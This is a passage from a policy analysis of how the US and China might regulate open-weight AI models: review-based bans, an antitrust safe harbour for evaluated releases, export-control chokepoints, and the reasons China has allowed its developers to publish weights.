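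MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail their reviews. Critics say copies would spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. He responds that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on cloud services such as Amazon's, and that American law can reach both. The ban would then push dangerous models underground without eliminating them, as bans on other goods do.

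This would work better for large models than for small ones. A model that needs eight expensive chips is hard to run without a cloud company, whereas one that fits on a laptop is easy to copy and use in secret. Cloud companies would also need a way to recognise banned models that had been renamed or altered. For services outside the reach of American law, MacCarthy relies on cooperation with other governments, especially China's. He argues that the United States would have more influence in negotiating this cooperation if every model had to pass a review before entering its market.

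### A safe harbour for evaluated releases

The leading American AI companies want a safe harbour (legal protection) from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it on the condition that companies that use it publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

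The aim is to give users a reliable alternative to Chinese models. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5 per cent. The Manhattan Institute blames this partly on American companies for releasing open weights too irregularly for other businesses to plan around.

The proposal would make evaluation a condition of publishing, which no current American law does. Its main difficulty is that a release must be strong enough to draw users away from Chinese models but still safe to publish. A model that beats the best existing open-weight model at programming may also beat it at hacking, which would add to the risk. The Manhattan Institute believes some models can meet both requirements but admits the range may be narrow.

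A fixed schedule could also pressure the evaluators. If a company risked losing its antitrust protection over a late release, everyone involved would have a reason to pass a doubtful model. The rules would need to let a company postpone the release or offer a weaker model, without penalty, if its model failed an evaluation. The evaluators would also have to test modified versions of each model.

### Where export controls can still act

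An export control lets the government require a licence before a company supplies a technology to foreigners. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

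The order took effect immediately because every user depended on Anthropic's servers. If the weights had been public, foreign users would have kept their copies. A compulsory kill switch would fail for the same reason, since a developer could build one into its own service but not into every private copy.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks after publication if officials apply them at the right "chokepoints", where a few companies control something that many users need. The hosts and cloud services that MacCarthy identifies are possible chokepoints, as are advanced chips. The United States has already tightened its rules on renting those chips to Chinese companies. Such controls can make large models harder to train and run, but they can't stop people from running a model they have already downloaded if they have the hardware.

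The developer is the easiest company to control, but only before it publishes the weights. Until then, it alone holds them, and an order could stop the upload. The government would need to know about a dangerous model in time, which is difficult if its review programme doesn't cover open-weight models. The government would also have little direct power over a Chinese developer that uploads weights from China.

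### China's guidance and binding rules

China has its own rules for AI, but its broadest document on AI safety, the AI Safety Governance Framework, is guidance rather than law. A national cybersecurity standards committee issued the first version in 2024, and version 3.0 appeared on 14 September 2026. Officials use such guidance to set out what they expect of developers and open-source communities. A company can't be fined just for not following it, but the authorities may later turn its recommendations into binding standards or regulations.

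The binding rules are most developed for services. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes detailed regulation of generative AI services hosted in China, particularly for political censorship and monitoring. An operator can follow such rules by filtering answers and checking users' identities. Neither measure affects copies run privately abroad, though these may still give the politically cautious answers the model learned in training.

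Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights. Since it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, he concludes that officials didn't consider the risks unacceptable. In July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for more openness in AI but also for security and better protection against loss of control. Webster reads this as a sign that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness and security.

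### Why China has allowed frontier weights

Publishing weights benefits China. Companies around the world build products on Chinese models, which improves the country's reputation and may win customers for its cloud services. Chinese start-ups gain attention from investors and engineers. Because they have too few advanced chips to serve all their potential users, publishing weights also helps them by letting other companies provide the computing power. Cheap Chinese models undercut American companies that charge high prices for closed ones.

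Officials have apparently seen the risks as smaller. Webster thinks a ban aimed at stopping dissidents from using open models to organise against the Communist Party is unlikely, though outsiders often expect the party to fear such use. Even with a model stripped of its political training, dissidents would have to reach the public through online platforms that verify identities and monitor what people write. The most capable models can also need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity.

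Webster considers cyberattacks a more plausible reason for China to change its policy. A Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos could help criminals or foreign governments attack China's own systems, and a disaster traced to it would damage the country's reputation. But China already faces skilled state hackers. Publishing a better model would most help attackers who have the expertise, computing power and motive but lack a good enough model, and Webster isn't sure that such attackers exist.

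A demonstration that a model could help someone make a biological weapon might also alarm China's leaders. They could respond by requiring developers to filter training data or train models to refuse, without banning open-weight releases. Evidence from tampering tests suggests that data filtering is the better option.

Chinese officials may also think they have time. Webster cites an estimate that the leading Chinese models are roughly six months behind the leading American ones, so American companies should run into new dangers first. China could then block its next releases or require extra safeguards. This would work only if the American companies noticed the danger and disclosed it quickly, and if Chinese models didn't reach the same ability sooner than expected.

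Companies may stop publishing their best weights even if the government doesn't order them to. DeepSeek's policy allows it to withhold a model for safety reasons, but commercial reasons may matter just as much. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, a decision Webster attributes mainly to the company's large cloud business. Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8, and now seeks a share of the revenue when other companies host them.
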